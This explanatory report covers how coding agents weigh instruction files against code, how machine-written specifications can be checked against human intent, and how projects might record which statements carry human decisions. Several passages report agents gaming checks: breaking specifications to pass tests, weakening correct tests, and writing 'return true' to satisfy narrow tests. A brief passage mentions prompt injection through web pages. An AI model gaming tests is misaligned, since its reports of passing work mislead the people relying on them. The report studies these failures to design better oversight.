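Xu and Wu attribute the power of instruction files to the channel through which their text reaches the model. AI companies train language models to rank instructions from the system, the developer, the user and tools by how far the model should trust each. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues call this ranking the instruction hierarchy in *IH-Challenge* (2026). One purpose is security, since a web page or a file may contain text that tells an agent to ignore its user. According to *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026), Wallace and colleagues trained models in 2024 to follow a lower-ranking request if it is compatible with the higher ones and to ignore it if it conflicts. Training on Guo and colleagues' newer data raised GPT-5-Mini's average score on 16 tests of this ability from 84.1% to 94.1%.

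Claude Code and Codex CLI both put the instruction file into a user message, while the model sees the code only as the output of a tool that opens files. An outdated sentence about the code in the instruction file therefore outranks the code itself. Claude Code also introduces the file with an emphatic statement that its instructions override default behaviour, but this statement can't be essential, because Codex CLI omits it and followed the file slightly more often than Claude Code did.

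This is a plausible account of the file's advantage over the code, but Xu and Wu did not test it directly. They never delivered the same rule as tool output or pasted the existing code into the user's message. Their extra sentence shows that agents follow an explicit ranking, which they might also do if channels made no difference. Other results are a harder test for the explanation:

| Comparison | How the texts reach the agent | What the channel predicts | Result |
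|---|---|---|---|
| Task description against contradictory tests | Description in the prompt, tests as project files | Agents follow the description | GPT-5 satisfied the tests in 54% of SWE-bench tasks |
| A rule and an example, each against existing code | Both in the task description | Both overrule the code | The rule succeeded in 59 trials of 60, the example in 38 |
| Notes and full transcripts of the same earlier sessions | Both loaded at the start | Similar effects | Sonnet 5 weakened correct tests in 82% of runs with notes and 1% with transcripts |
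| Code for the same resource and code for another one | Both as tool output | No difference | Agents adopted the pattern in 96% and 4% of trials |

Agents' tendency to follow the tests over the description suggests that they are also influenced by whatever signals that the task is finished. ImpossibleBench let agents submit up to ten times and told them which tests had failed. Allowing repeated submissions raised the average rate of breaking the specification from 33% to 38%. Ozer and Nti made passing the tests the stated condition for acceptance. When agents had another acceptable way to finish, such as flagging the task for a person, most models broke the specification much less. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol broke the specification in 86% of Ozer and Nti's episodes, but declined to finish over 96% of Liang and colleagues' runs, where the prompt discouraged solutions that broke the specification.

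The form of a text also affects how much agents follow it. Notes had more effect than transcripts, and a rule had more effect than an example, even though the two texts in each pair arrived by the same channel. A short general instruction leaves less for the agent to infer, which also makes it easier to misapply, as with the notes about outdated tests.

Agents follow instructions over the project only where they can carry them out. An agent told to use `print` can do so in a project that uses logging, so `print` ends up in the program. An agent can't run tests in a folder that no longer exists, and agents that noticed the error almost always looked for the real folder. In effect, agents rely on the project for what exists and on instructions for what to write, which is close to the distinction between descriptive and normative ground truth. This division would be sensible if instruction files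 contained only norms, but they also contain descriptions of the code, and agents follow those as rules too.

Channel, success signal and form leave much unexplained. The two Claude models in Ozer and Nti's experiment never broke the specification, although they had the same prompt and tests as the other five models. Their training may be the cause, but the experiment can't show which part of it. Claude Code followed Xu and Wu's stale files in most kinds of choice, but less than half the time for choices about amounts of money or configuration. Nobody has explained why the file that lists tasks had so much influence in Zhu and colleagues' service. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (2026) found that agents consistently follow some instructions in these files and never follow others, although all the instructions arrive in the same way. The results differed between agents and kinds of instruction.

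The channel also doesn't depend on who wrote a line. If an agent records the savings website's 60-minute limit in a code comment, later agents will receive it as tool output. If it records the limit in AGENTS.md, they will receive it as an instruction with the same standing as a rule from the bank's security team. The experiments suggest that they will usually follow that instruction even if somebody has since corrected the limit in the code to 30 minutes.

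## How can a machine-written specification be checked against what people want?

A mistake in a machine-written spec can affect everything agents build from it. Tests and proofs can show whether code matches a spec, but no comparable check exists for the spec itself. Lahiri argues that only the user can judge it, because the intent exists only in the user's head. An earlier paper, *Evaluating LLM-driven User-Intent Formalization for Verification-Aware Languages* (Lahiri, 2024), adds that no algorithm can ensure that a spec matches intent. Tools can still reduce the user's work, mainly by finding the few points where the user's answer matters.

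### Two readings of one request

Suppose a user asks for a function that removes duplicates from a list of numbers. Given [1, 2, 3, 2, 4], the function could keep one copy of each number and return [1, 2, 3, 4], or drop every number that appears more than once and return [1, 3, 4]. Lahiri reports that a typical language model writes the first version. A user who wanted the second gets code that looks fine and runs without errors.

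Lahiri's remedy is intent formalization, in which a model translates the request into statements that a computer can check. The user can then see which reading the model chose. One test, with [1, 3, 4] as the expected result, would settle this case. A postcondition, which is a condition on the result for every possible input, covers more:

- Every number in the result occurs exactly once in the original list.
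- Every number that occurs exactly once in the original list is in the result.

These two statements from Lahiri's example rule out [1, 2, 3, 4], but they accept [4, 3, 1] and even [1, 1, 3, 4], because they don't restrict the order of the result or how often a number may appear in it. Someone writing a specification can easily settle the ambiguity they were thinking about and leave another open.

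Lahiri distinguishes intent formalization from autoformalization, the machine translation of prose into a formal language. Autoformalization aims to translate a complete text faithfully, but a request to a coding agent is rarely complete, so intent formalization has to determine what the request left unspecified. Lahiri would begin with a few tests at the most ambiguous points and write a full formal specification only where the software has to be very reliable.

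### Too strict or too loose

A spec can go wrong by rejecting behaviour that people want or by accepting behaviour that they don't. Lahiri calls a spec sound if it accepts correct behaviour and complete if it rejects incorrect behaviour. A tool can estimate both from a set of tests, each with an input and its correct output, before anyone has written the program:

1. To estimate soundness, the tool checks whether the spec accepts every correct output.
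2. To estimate completeness, it changes the outputs so that they become wrong, and counts how many of the wrong ones the spec rejects.

Lahiri applied this to a spec that GPT-4 had written in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in program verifier. The function should return the elements that two lists, a and b, have in common. The spec required the result to contain no repeats, and also required that

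x ∈ result ⇒ x ∈ a and x ∈ b

Expert reviewers had labelled this spec "strong". But the arrow goes only one way. It says that everything in the result must be in both lists, and not that everything in both lists must be in the result. An empty result contains nothing that could break the rule, so a program that always returns an empty list satisfies the spec. The correction is to make the arrow go both ways:

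x ∈ result ⇔ x ∈ a and x ∈ b

The table applies both versions to the lists [1, 2, 3] and [2, 3, 4].

| Output | Is it correct? | Does the original spec accept it? | Does the corrected spec accept it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| [2, 3] | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| [ ] | No | Yes | No |
| [2] | No | Yes | No |
| [2, 3, 3] | No | No | No |
| [1, 2, 3] | No | No | No |

Both versions are sound on this test. The original rejects two of the four wrong outputs, for a completeness of 50%, and the corrected version rejects all four. Both also accept [3, 2], which is a mistake only if the user cares about order. Across the whole evaluation, Lahiri's metrics revealed three specs that the experts had mislabelled and two with copy-and-paste inconsistencies.

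The metrics are only as reliable as the tests. If an agent misreads the bank's intent as ending sessions half an hour after login, and writes both the spec and the tests from that reading, the spec can still score 100% on both measures. Somebody who knows the intent has to write the tests, or at least approve them. The choice of wrong outputs also matters, because a spec may reject absurd results but still accept the mistakes that programmers and agents tend to make.

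### Asking about the cases that differ

People find it hard to think of enough examples in advance. TiCoder, a system that Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation*, describe, proposes the examples and asks the user to judge them:

1. The user describes a function in prose.
2. A language model writes several candidate programs and several tests.
3. TiCoder runs every test on every candidate.
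4. It shows the user the test that divides the candidates most evenly.
5. The user answers that the test is right, that it is wrong, or that the function has no defined result for that input. In one version, the user can also supply the correct output.
6. TiCoder discards the candidates that conflict with the answer, and repeats the last three steps until it reaches a set number of questions or runs out of tests.
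7. The user receives the remaining programs and the approved tests.

TiCoder scores each test by counting the candidate programs that pass and those that fail, then dividing the smaller count by the larger. Suppose a model writes eight programs for the request "end sessions after half an hour", and four of them count from login while four count from the last activity. One test logs in, waits 31 minutes and expects a refusal. All eight programs pass, so the test scores 0/8 = 0. Another test logs in, keeps clicking for 31 minutes and expects the session to be still open. Four programs pass and four fail, so the test scores 4/4 = 1. TiCoder asks the bank's manager about this second test because either answer eliminates half the candidates.

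In an example from the paper, a user requests a function that accepts lowercase sequences joined with an underscore. Some candidate functions accept "aa_bb_cc" and others don't, so TiCoder asks the user whether that string should be accepted. The user says no, because they wanted exactly two sequences. Few people would have thought to mention that limit in the request.

Fakhoury and colleagues tested TiCoder with 15 programmers, who had to judge whether AI-generated code was correct. According to Lahiri, the programmers judged correctly 40% of the time without TiCoder and 84% of the time with it. They also reported less mental effort when using it. This is a large effect for a tool that asks users a few yes-or-no questions, though the sample was small and the tasks were short functions from benchmarks.

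In the larger experiment, Fakhoury and colleagues used the correct program, rather than people, to answer TiCoder's questions while four models worked on two sets of Python problems. Within five questions, the share of problems for which the model's first answer was right rose by about 46 percentage points on average. A real user will sometimes answer wrongly or not know. The researchers also warn that the method may not scale to tests that need an elaborate set-up, because users may be unable to judge them.

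TiCoder also depends on the candidate programs disagreeing. If all eight programs count from login, the test with 31 minutes of clicking scores zero and goes to the bottom of the list. Separate agents in the experiment at Meta tended to fill a gap in a spec with the same wrong solution, so this could happen often. Sampling from several models, or asking one model to list other readings of the request before it writes code, might produce more varied programs.

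### Translating the spec back into prose

A user who can't read a formal spec can read a back-translation, which is a model's description of the spec in ordinary language. A person or another model then compares the description with the original request. Clover, described earlier, used the same idea for some of its checks.

Liu, Parthasarathy and Murali (2026), in *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions*, found that plain back-translation worked poorly because the models comparing the texts were too sensitive to differences in wording. Their system, Monty, instead has a model split the original text and the back-translated description into clauses. The model checks that each clause in one has a match in the other, in both directions, and gives a score between −1 and 1. Monty averages eight such scores and discards formalizations whose average is below 0.6.

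One example concerns a Java method that inserts an element into a list. According to the prose, if the index is valid, the inserted element will be at that index afterwards. One formal version treated an index as valid only if it was less than the size of the list, which leaves out insertion at the end, where the index equals the size. The description repeated "less than", the model identified the missing case, and the version scored 0.525.

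Another version crashed when the inserted element was null, Java's marker for a missing value. Its description said that the element at the index "equals the inserted element", which matches the original perfectly, and it scored 1. The translation didn't show the formula's problem with null, and ordinary English has no short way of showing it. In the bank's case, a formula that counts 30 minutes from login might likewise be translated as "sessions end after half an hour", which is what the manager typed.

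The clause check was a weak guide overall. Given one faithful and one unfaithful formalization, it would rank the faithful one higher about 66% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A model that compared the formula directly with the prose, without back-translation, reached 62%. Liu and colleagues write that the score is not an oracle for correctness.

Monty therefore also runs each formalization against the code. It keeps the best-scoring version that the code satisfies and the best-scoring version that the code violates, then looks for a case where the two give different results and asks the user about it. In the example above, it would ask what should happen with null. On 416 assertions about Java classes, 85.3% of GPT-oss's first formalizations were right, compared with 92.8% of those Monty returned. The gain was smaller with stronger models. On a subset of 96 assertions, accuracy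 with Claude Opus 4.8 rose from 90.6% to 92.6%.

These figures are probably favourable. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the prose for those 416 assertions from the correct formulas, so its meaning was known, and the researchers again used the correct formula in place of a user. All 416 assertions were also true of the code. On 66 assertions that the researchers deliberately made false, GPT-oss's first attempt was right only 54.5% of the time, and 61.3% of what Monty returned was right. Liu and colleagues suggest that models are biased towards assertions that look valid. Such a bias is a serious problem for anyone using a spec to find bugs, because a faithful spec must fail when the code is wrong.

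Prose requirements often allow several formal translations. In *When Verification Is Not Agreement*, Maji (2026) had GPT-4.1-mini formalize the entry criteria of clinical trials twice, once with a prompt asking for a literal reading and once with a prompt asking for the clinical intent. The two versions agreed for only 59.3% of 91 documents.

Another approach is to make the formal language easy enough for the user to read directly. *Towards Formal Verification of LLM-Generated Code from Natural Language Prompts* (Councilman, Fu and colleagues, 2025) introduces a query language close to English for Ansible, a tool that configures computers. The user confirms the query, and a verifier checks the generated code against it. On 21 tasks, the verifier proved 83% of the correct programs correct and identified 92% of the incorrect ones.

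Their account of what the user's confirmation can achieve applies beyond the tool. Nobody can directly test whether a program is acceptable to the user, because only the user knows what is acceptable and the user can't read the program. A good query accepts every program that the user would accept, but usually accepts others as well. For example, "create a file at /some/path" doesn't specify the file's contents, its owner or who may read it. In Lahiri's terms, the query is sound but incomplete, and a user who confirms it may not notice what is missing.

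### Is the fault in the spec or in the test?

When a test written from a spec fails on a program that people trust, either the test or the spec may be wrong. Egashira, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *TestSuiteBench*, had to separate these cases in order to build a benchmark. They took 165 open-source command-line programs and had an agent write a spec of each from its existing tests. Other agents then wrote a new program and a new set of tests from the spec alone. For each failure, a further agent decided where the fault lay:

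- The spec contradicted the real behaviour. The agent had to quote the offending sentence word for word, and the researchers' system rejected quotations that were not in the spec.
- The spec was silent or ambiguous.
- The spec was clear enough, and the new program or test was wrong.

The researchers had agents repair the spec and repeated the process until fewer than 5% of the failing tests were due to the spec. The best agent, Claude Opus 5, then wrote tests, and 96.1% of them passed on the original program, so it had evidently interpreted the specs correctly. But the tests caught only 55.5% of the mutants, which are copies of the program that each break one requirement. In one case, the spec allowed a search command to take several files, and the mutant ignored the second. GPT-5.6 Sol tested the command with only one file, so it missed the fault.

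Remaining ambiguity in the specs doesn't explain this. When Sol could also run the original program to see the right answers, its share of valid tests rose from 94.4% to 98.4%, but the share of mutants caught rose only from 37.7% to 38.1%. The developers' own documentation was much worse than the repaired specs. On 30 programs, using it instead of the spec cut Sol's score from 25.5% to 4.0% and tripled the rate of failures due to gaps in the text.

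This means that a team with a machine-written spec can't rely on a passing test suite to show that the program meets every requirement. But agents can find many gaps in the spec with little effort by trying to build from it. Egashira and colleagues could settle each dispute by running the original program, but a team building something new has no such program and would have to ask a person.

The original program was also the standard for the specs, so they could inherit its bugs. The researchers found that 20 specs required an error message to name a particular line of the source code, such as line 24 of main.rs, which no user wants. Repeated attempts to build from the specs had not removed this requirement because it was clear and agents could implement and test it.

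### A theorem that people could read

Mathematics offers a much more favourable case. The Riemann hypothesis, first conjectured in 1859, concerns the zeros of a function that governs how prime numbers are spread. Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, found a proof with Claude and published it on 20 November 2026. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, and nobody could read it all. Nobody had to, because a computer checked the steps and people needed to check only the statement:

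If ζ(s) = 0, s is not −2, −4, −6, …, and s ≠ 1, then the real part of s is 1/2.

The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the result the next day, after checking four things:

1. The formal statement really is the Riemann hypothesis. It comes from Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, and experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it.
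2. The code compiles. Dozens of people compiled it.
3. The code proves that statement and not a similar one. The community put the statement in a separate file that imports only Mathlib, and two independent tools confirmed that it matches the theorem Alpöge proved.
4. The proof is valid. Several independent checkers accepted it.

The third check guards against a theorem whose content doesn't match its name. In *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Sutherland (2026) also confirmed that all 8,322 Mathlib files were identical to the official copies. If somebody had altered the definition of ζ in one of them, the statement would have looked the same but meant something else.

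The statement was also not shaped to suit this proof, because Loeffler and Stoll (2025) had published a formal version in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* sixteen months earlier. Even so, experts had needed to correct it. According to Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines*, Loeffler's first version lacked the condition s ≠ 1, and Kevin Buzzard and Jordan Ellenberg pointed out the problem. The function ζ has no value at 1, but Lean requires every function to have a value everywhere, so the library assigns one. If that value had been 0, the statement without the condition would have been false for a reason unrelated to prime numbers. The value turned out to be about −0.977, so the condition makes no difference.

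The formal statements of other theorems are harder to check. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who are learning Lean, gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. The formal statement of the Hodge conjecture needs over 10,000 lines of definitions that Mathlib lacks. A machine-checked classification of the finite simple groups depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and the post's author had met nobody who claimed to have checked the most intricate definitions. Of 290 papers that OpenAI released with Lean code in October 2026, around 38 had code that didn't state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had not claimed that it did.

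Xena considers the proof the best evidence that the statement about simple groups is right. If a definition had accidentally left out one of the groups, the theorem would be false and nobody could have proved it. This reasoning rules out only errors that make a statement too strong. An error that makes a statement too weak makes it easier to prove, as with the spec for common elements, which an empty list satisfies.

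### Why software rarely has so short a statement

The statement of the Riemann hypothesis is short because mathematicians have already agreed on its terms. Mathlib defines complex numbers and ζ, and many people have used and tested those definitions in other proofs. A bank has no such library for "activity", "saver" or "application form", so its spec has to define them, and people have to check the definitions as well as the rules.

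Most programs also have to do many unrelated things. In TestSuiteBench, the median program had 7,008 lines and the median spec had 5,635 words. Each option and error message was a separate choice, so no single sentence in the spec implies the rest, as a theorem might. A mathematician can accept any valid proof, but users may not accept every program that meets the spec, because they also notice behavior it doesn't mention.

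A theorem is also not about the people who will use it. The 30-minute limit, however, protects savers only if it suits how they use the library's computers, which no proof about the code can establish.

Some software is closer to mathematics. Lahiri describes 3DGen, which turned the published standards for 20 network formats into formal specs and then into parsers with proofs of correctness. Engineers had already argued over those standards and written them down in detail. In an ordinary system, a few properties may also be short and important enough to be worth reading carefully, such as a rule that no saver can see another saver's account.

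A team could protect such rules as the Lean community did, by keeping them in a small separate file with their definitions and having a tool confirm that the agents proved exactly those rules. The team would need to read the definitions most closely. For example, if "activity" includes a page refreshing itself, a session at the library will stay open as long as the browser does, even though the proof that it ends after 30 minutes without activity is still valid.

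## Can a project record which statements carry human decisions?

A rule in a small protected file has clear authority, but most specs mix a few decisions with other material. Suppose an agent drafts the savings website's spec and the product manager chooses the time limit. Three statements in the file might have quite different standing:

| Statement in the spec | Where it came from | What to do if the code differs |
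|---|---|---|
| A session ends after 30 minutes without activity | The product manager chose it | Correct the code |
| The function `expire_session` enforces the limit | The agent read it in the code | Correct the spec |
| The site warns the saver five minutes earlier | The agent added it unprompted | Ask a person |

Letting the whole file override the code, or ranking the spec above the tests in a one-sentence rule, would treat all three alike. A project could instead give authority to individual statements and record which of them a person decided.

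### What the record has to contain

For the session limit, the record might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Statement | SESSION-1, version 2: a session ends after 30 minutes without activity |
| Decided by | The product manager for online savings |
| Date | 4 November 2026 |
| Source | The manager's message, and notes from a meeting about savers who use library computers |
| Replaced | Version 1: 60 minutes, which an agent copied from the code and nobody approved |
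| Derived from it | The constant in the login module, two tests and a sentence on the help page, each marked "version 2" |

A team that finds 60 in the code can now see that the only recorded source of that number is an agent's description. The 60 is probably a leftover or an agent's mistake, unless somebody chose it later without updating the record. The team can also follow the link to the manager's message to check whether an agent changed the meaning when it turned the message into a rule.

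Recording which statements carry human decisions is not difficult. *IDEA2* (2026) describes a tool for designing ontologies, which are formal vocabularies for a field of knowledge. For each question the ontology should be able to answer, the tool records whether a language model extracted it or a person wrote it, along with the model's version and settings. It also keeps links to the source document, earlier wordings and the result of each review. It is harder to keep the code and tests connected to the right statement, and to ensure that the "decided by" entry is true.

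### Citing a requirement in the code

An agent can connect them by citing a requirement wherever it writes code. *Citation Discipline in Spec-Driven Development* (Panda, 2026) tested a system called traceSDD, in which every non-trivial line ends with a comment such as [REQ-003.1.2]. A program collects the cited numbers and reports any that are missing from the spec. Searching for a number also lists every line that cites it, which could fill in much of the "derived from it" field.

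Panda had two models write short Python programs, then planted unrequested additions in some of them, such as an extra function or import. All the additions passed the ordinary tests.

| | Claude Sonnet 4.6, 20 tasks | GLM-5-turbo, 50 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Planted additions found with citations | 86.4% | 88.0% |
| Planted additions found without citations | 0% | 0% |
| Similarity of separately written programs, with citations | 0.54 | 0.51 |
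| Similarity of separately written programs, without citations | 0.75 | 0.64 |

The check raised no false alarms in 210 runs on correct programs. But the citations made the agents less consistent, lowering their similarity scores (a score of 1 means the text is identical once comments are removed).

The detection rates are weak evidence of how well the program catches real mistakes. Panda gave the planted lines nonexistent requirement numbers, which are exactly what the program checks for, and the program missed additions that had no citation. The 0% is equally predictable, since without citations the program has nothing to look up. An agent that misreads a rule will probably cite the right number beside the wrong code. If it sets the session limit to 60 and cites the requirement for 30, the program will find that the requirement exists and report no problem.

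### An intact link to an outdated rule

Citations can also stay valid after the requirement has changed. *Why Passing Tests Can Miss a Changed Requirement* (Markus Eisele, 2026) describes an example built with IBM's coding agent Bob. The design for a shopping cart changed its policy from 30 days to 90, but the code kept 30. Every requirement number was still linked to its code and tests, and the old tests still passed because nobody had updated their expected results.

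This is one example from a podcast, but the problem is general. A requirement number shows which rule a test is about but not which version of the rule it checks, so the record for the session limit marks each derived item with a version. If the manager changes the limit to 20 minutes, the rule becomes version 3, and a tool can list everything still marked "version 2". Somebody then has to check each item, because an agent could change the mark to 3 without changing the test.

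*Executable Code Knowledge* (Gao, 2026) automates part of this with hashes, short fingerprints that change whenever the text behind them changes. A developer attaches a statement of intent, a contract and a test command to an important function. When the test passes, the tool stores hashes of the function and the attached material. If any of them later changes, the tool marks the whole unit as stale until somebody validates it again.

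Gao attached such records to 17 functions in three small public Python libraries. The tool flagged all 50 edits to a function, its stated intent or its test command, and none of 17 unrelated edits in the same files. A plain instruction file with the same guidance flagged none of the 50, because a plain file can't detect changes. Gao made the edits for the experiment, so the results don't show whether developers would keep the records up to date in ordinary work. The plain file was at least as good for helping an agent choose which tests to run. An agent named exactly the right tests in all 11 tasks with the file and in 9 of 11 with the full records. Gao therefore suggests generating instruction files from the records.

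Gao notes that a changed fingerprint doesn't prove that the meaning has changed. An unchanged fingerprint can also be misleading. The savings website keeps its time limit in a constant outside the function that refuses late requests, so if an agent changes the constant to 60, the function's fingerprint stays the same. The attached test could still catch the change if it checks the limit and somebody runs it. In Eisele's example, the fingerprints would have helped only if the cart policy was part of the function's own record, because editing a separate design document wouldn't change them.

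### Blocking a merge when spec and code diverge

Grabowski (2026), in *The Spec Growth Engine*, wants to stop specs and code from diverging before a change is merged. Each part of the system has its own spec, divided into a contract that other parts may rely on and a design that they may not rely on. The agent changes the spec and the code in the same commit. A program that uses no language model then compares the dependencies in the specs with the imports in the code. It blocks the merge if one part uses another without declaring it in its spec, or if a source file belongs to no spec.

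According to Grabowski, this makes silent divergence "a structural impossibility", but that is true only of the structure, at most. This comparison would not catch a change from 30 to 60, because the change adds no import. If the contract contains a promise that no test covers, the program only gives a warning.

*Implementing the Spec Growth Engine* (2026), a companion paper, describes an engine that counts a part of the system as verified only after its tests have passed, and cancels that status after any later change. The engine also sorts changes by how much they could break. If an agent rewords a guarantee that other parts depend on, the change stays pending until a person accepts it. An agent can request permission to deviate from a rule, but only a person can grant it, and each permission has an owner and an expiry date.

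However, the engine evaluates a change mainly by what depends on it, regardless of who made the original decision. During an agent run, it automatically accepts new acceptance criteria if its checks pass. If the 30-minute limit is an acceptance criterion and an agent changes it to 60, along with the code and the test, the engine would accept the change and show it in a report that might go unread. The bank could make such a change wait for a person by putting the limit in the contract and declaring that part of the system protected.

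### Compiling instructions into checks

*ContextCov* (Sharma, 2026) uses language models to turn each rule in an instruction file into a check on the agent's work. If the rule is "NEVER use npm run compile", the system blocks that command. Other checks search the code for forbidden patterns or imports. A language model evaluates the rules that no simple program can decide, and these checks can only give warnings. Each check keeps the original sentence, its heading and the model's rewording, so a developer can compare them.

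Sharma tried the system on 300 tasks from 12 public Python projects. With the checks, 88.3% of the finished changes broke no rule, compared with 67.0% when the agent had only the instruction file and 50.3% when another model commented on its work. The agent also solved slightly more of the tasks with the checks, 57.3% against 53.0%.

The compliance figures come from ContextCov's own checks, and agents using ContextCov received feedback from those same checks, which favours the system. When Sharma had a language model review the finished changes, it found no violations in 30.1% of those made with ContextCov and 29.2% of those made with the instruction file alone. Sharma thinks the model was flagging other issues, which is possible, but the size of the improvement remains uncertain. A language model also wrote the instruction files from the projects' documentation and settings, so the experiment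 doesn't show how ContextCov handles the vaguer rules that people write.

ContextCov enforces statements in AGENTS.md regardless of who wrote them. If an agent copies the 60-minute limit from old code into that file, ContextCov might turn it into a check that blocks the correct limit. A team that recorded the origin of each statement could let only human decisions block a change and have all other statements produce warnings.

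| Mechanism | What it can detect | Where the author tested it |
|---|---|---|
| Spec Growth Engine | Undeclared dependencies, files without a spec, missing or outdated test results | A worked example and small agent runs by Grabowski |
| Citations | References to requirements that don't exist | 70 short Python tasks, with additions planted by Panda |
| Executable Code Knowledge | Changes to a function or its record since the last validation | 17 functions in three public libraries, with edits by Gao |
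| ContextCov | Forbidden commands, code patterns and dependencies | 300 tasks in 12 public projects, with instruction files written by a model |

The Spec Growth Engine and traceSDD have been tested only on their authors' own small projects or tasks. The other two were tested on public code, but with rules or records that were new to that code. None of the four experiments measured whether a statement matched what a person had decided.

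### Tests that the coding agent can't see

People can also record a decision as an acceptance test that the coding agent never sees. The agent then can't rewrite the test or write code that satisfies only the example in it. *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* (McCarthy, 2026) describes this approach at StrongDM, which makes software for controlling access to computer systems. People there neither write nor review the code. Early on, the agents took shortcuts such as writing `return true` to pass a narrow test. The team now writes scenarios that describe what users should be able to do, and often stores them outside the codebase.

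A language model judges the results. The team measures "satisfaction", the share of attempts across all the scenarios that would probably satisfy the user. It built imitations of outside services such as Slack and Google Docs so that it could run thousands of scenarios an hour. The programmer Simon Willison compares the hidden scenarios to testing by an outside quality-assurance team, which is effective but expensive.

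McCarthy gives no figures for defects or failed releases, so we cannot judge how well this works. The ImpossibleBench experiments described earlier are better evidence that hiding tests can work, though it also reduced the number of tasks solved.

The quality of hidden scenarios depends on the people or models that write them. StrongDM says that people define the intent and the scenarios. But McCarthy also shows an interface for curating "synthetic" scenarios, which suggests that a model drafts at least some of them. That model may share the coding agent's misreadings. The agents also keep working until the results are good enough, and they learn something about the hidden scenarios from every failure reported to them.

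An average can hide the failure of an important rule. If 2 of 100 scenarios test the session limit and the program fails only those two, its satisfaction is still 98%. A team could require every scenario that comes from a recorded human decision to pass, and use the average for the rest. The scenarios that must pass also need version marks. In Eisele's example, a hidden test that still expected 30 days would reject code that correctly uses 90, and the coding agent could not find out why.

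Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* objects that a maker of security software is treating human code review as an obstacle. The objection is serious because a scenario checks what users do and may never trigger a security hole that a reviewer would notice in the code.

### What the records cost

People have to read what they approve, and Eisele warns in *When AI Writes the Code, Specifications Need an Exit Strategy* that agents that draft specs give them far more to review and keep aligned. Teams using one popular workflow reviewed plans of up to 1,000 lines, and the code could still differ from them. Eisele would delete most of a spec once the change has shipped and move the lasting facts into tests, database rules and access policies. Eisele would keep a short written record only where the reason for a decision has no other place, because recording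 every small choice "hides the few decisions that matter".

This is a good argument against keeping a full record for every sentence in a spec. The session limit, unlike a function name, deserves one because it affects what savers experience and the reason for it isn't visible in the code. But a database rule or a test doesn't show who chose the value in it, so even a team that follows Eisele's advice needs to record a line or two about each important choice.

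False alarms take time too. Sharma's checks flagged 5,435 possible violations in the projects' existing code. People examined a sample of 384 and found that about 17% were not violations. If that rate holds for the rest, more than 900 of the flags were false alarms. The checks are strict partly by design. The statement "Use pnpm" makes the system block three other package managers, even if its author had only one part of the project in mind. Grabowski's engine similarly treats any rewording of a guaranteed property as a possible break, because it can't determine whether the new wording strengthens or weakens the guarantee. After enough needless warnings, people may approve changes without reading them, and the "decided by" field will then name people who didn't make the decisions.

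Agents can do much of the record-keeping, but they make mistakes. In *Fidelity Probes for Specification--Code Alignment* (2026), an expert checked 30 edits an automated system had made to a specification and found that five introduced incorrect claims. Such an error is especially harmful in a provenance record, because people consult the record when they don't know which artifact to believe.

Records can also have large gaps even when people have a strong reason to keep them. Pinto and colleagues studied students who had to save every session with their agents as part of a graded assignment. Three of the 18 teams saved none, and only 48% of the agents' commits fell within two hours of a saved session. In one project, the agent made all ten commits under its own name, so the commit history doesn't show which student was directing it. Even a saved session may not contain a human decision. Of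 the prompts the researchers could read, 13% were three words or fewer, such as "continue".

The "decided by" field therefore needs stricter protection than the rest of the record. An agent can propose a statement, link its source and list what depends on it, but approving the statement should require a login the agent can't use. In the unsupervised mode of Grabowski's engine, a reviewer model makes some decisions in the person's place, and the person confirms or reverses them after the run. Until the person does so, the field should name the model.

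## What does alignment to intent mean when a machine wrote the specification?

If approval requires a login that agents can't use, the record can show that the product manager approved the 30-minute limit, but not that the manager wanted it. When an agent writes the first draft of a spec, the person who approves it may never have thought about half of its contents. People who talk about aligning a spec with human intent usually assume that the intent came first. Researchers in AI alignment, who try to make AI systems do what people want, have exact terms for the different things an agent could follow. They also have a way to calculate from a written objective what its writer wants, but it assumes that the writer is a person.

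### Instructions, intentions, preferences and interests

*Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) distinguishes six possible targets for alignment. The table applies them to the manager who typed "end sessions after half an hour".

| Target | What the agent does | What this could mean for the savings website |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | What the person tells it to do | End every session half an hour after login, even in the middle of a form |
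| Expressed intentions | What the person means | End a session after 30 minutes without activity |
| Revealed preferences | What the person's behaviour suggests they prefer | Allow 60 minutes, because the manager left that limit in place for years |
| Informed preferences | What the person would want if rational and informed | End a session after five minutes in libraries, where the next visitor soon sits down |
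| Interests | What is objectively best for the person | For a saver, keep both the account and the half-finished form safe |
| Values | What it morally ought to do, as a person or society sees it | Give more time to savers who read slowly, even if the manager never thought of them |

Gabriel finds fairly clear agreement among researchers that agents should not follow instructions too literally. King Midas asked for everything he touched to turn to gold, and his wish was granted literally. Following the manager's intention avoids this mistake, but an intention can also be misinformed. A manager who doesn't know how busy library computers are may sincerely intend a limit that leaves accounts open to strangers.

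Behaviour is also an unreliable guide to preferences, because the same behaviour fits many different preferences, a problem researchers call degeneracy. An agent could therefore be wrong to treat the bank's old code as a record of what the bank wanted just because the bank ran it for years. The manager may have wanted 60 minutes, never looked at the setting, or been too busy to change it. People also adapt to what they have, so savers who often lose forms may have stopped complaining.

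*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that people construct preferences from their values, norms and reasons, so a preference is evidence of those reasons rather than the final target. If so, the reason "savers use library computers" may be more useful to an agent than the number 30, since the reason also applies to cases where the manager gave no number.

An agent aligned to interests or values may have to override the manager, and few banks would want a coding agent to do that on its own judgment. Gabriel favours principles that combine several targets, such as John Stuart Mill's rule that people may act as they wish unless they harm others. Under that rule, the manager could choose any limit for the website that doesn't expose savers' accounts.

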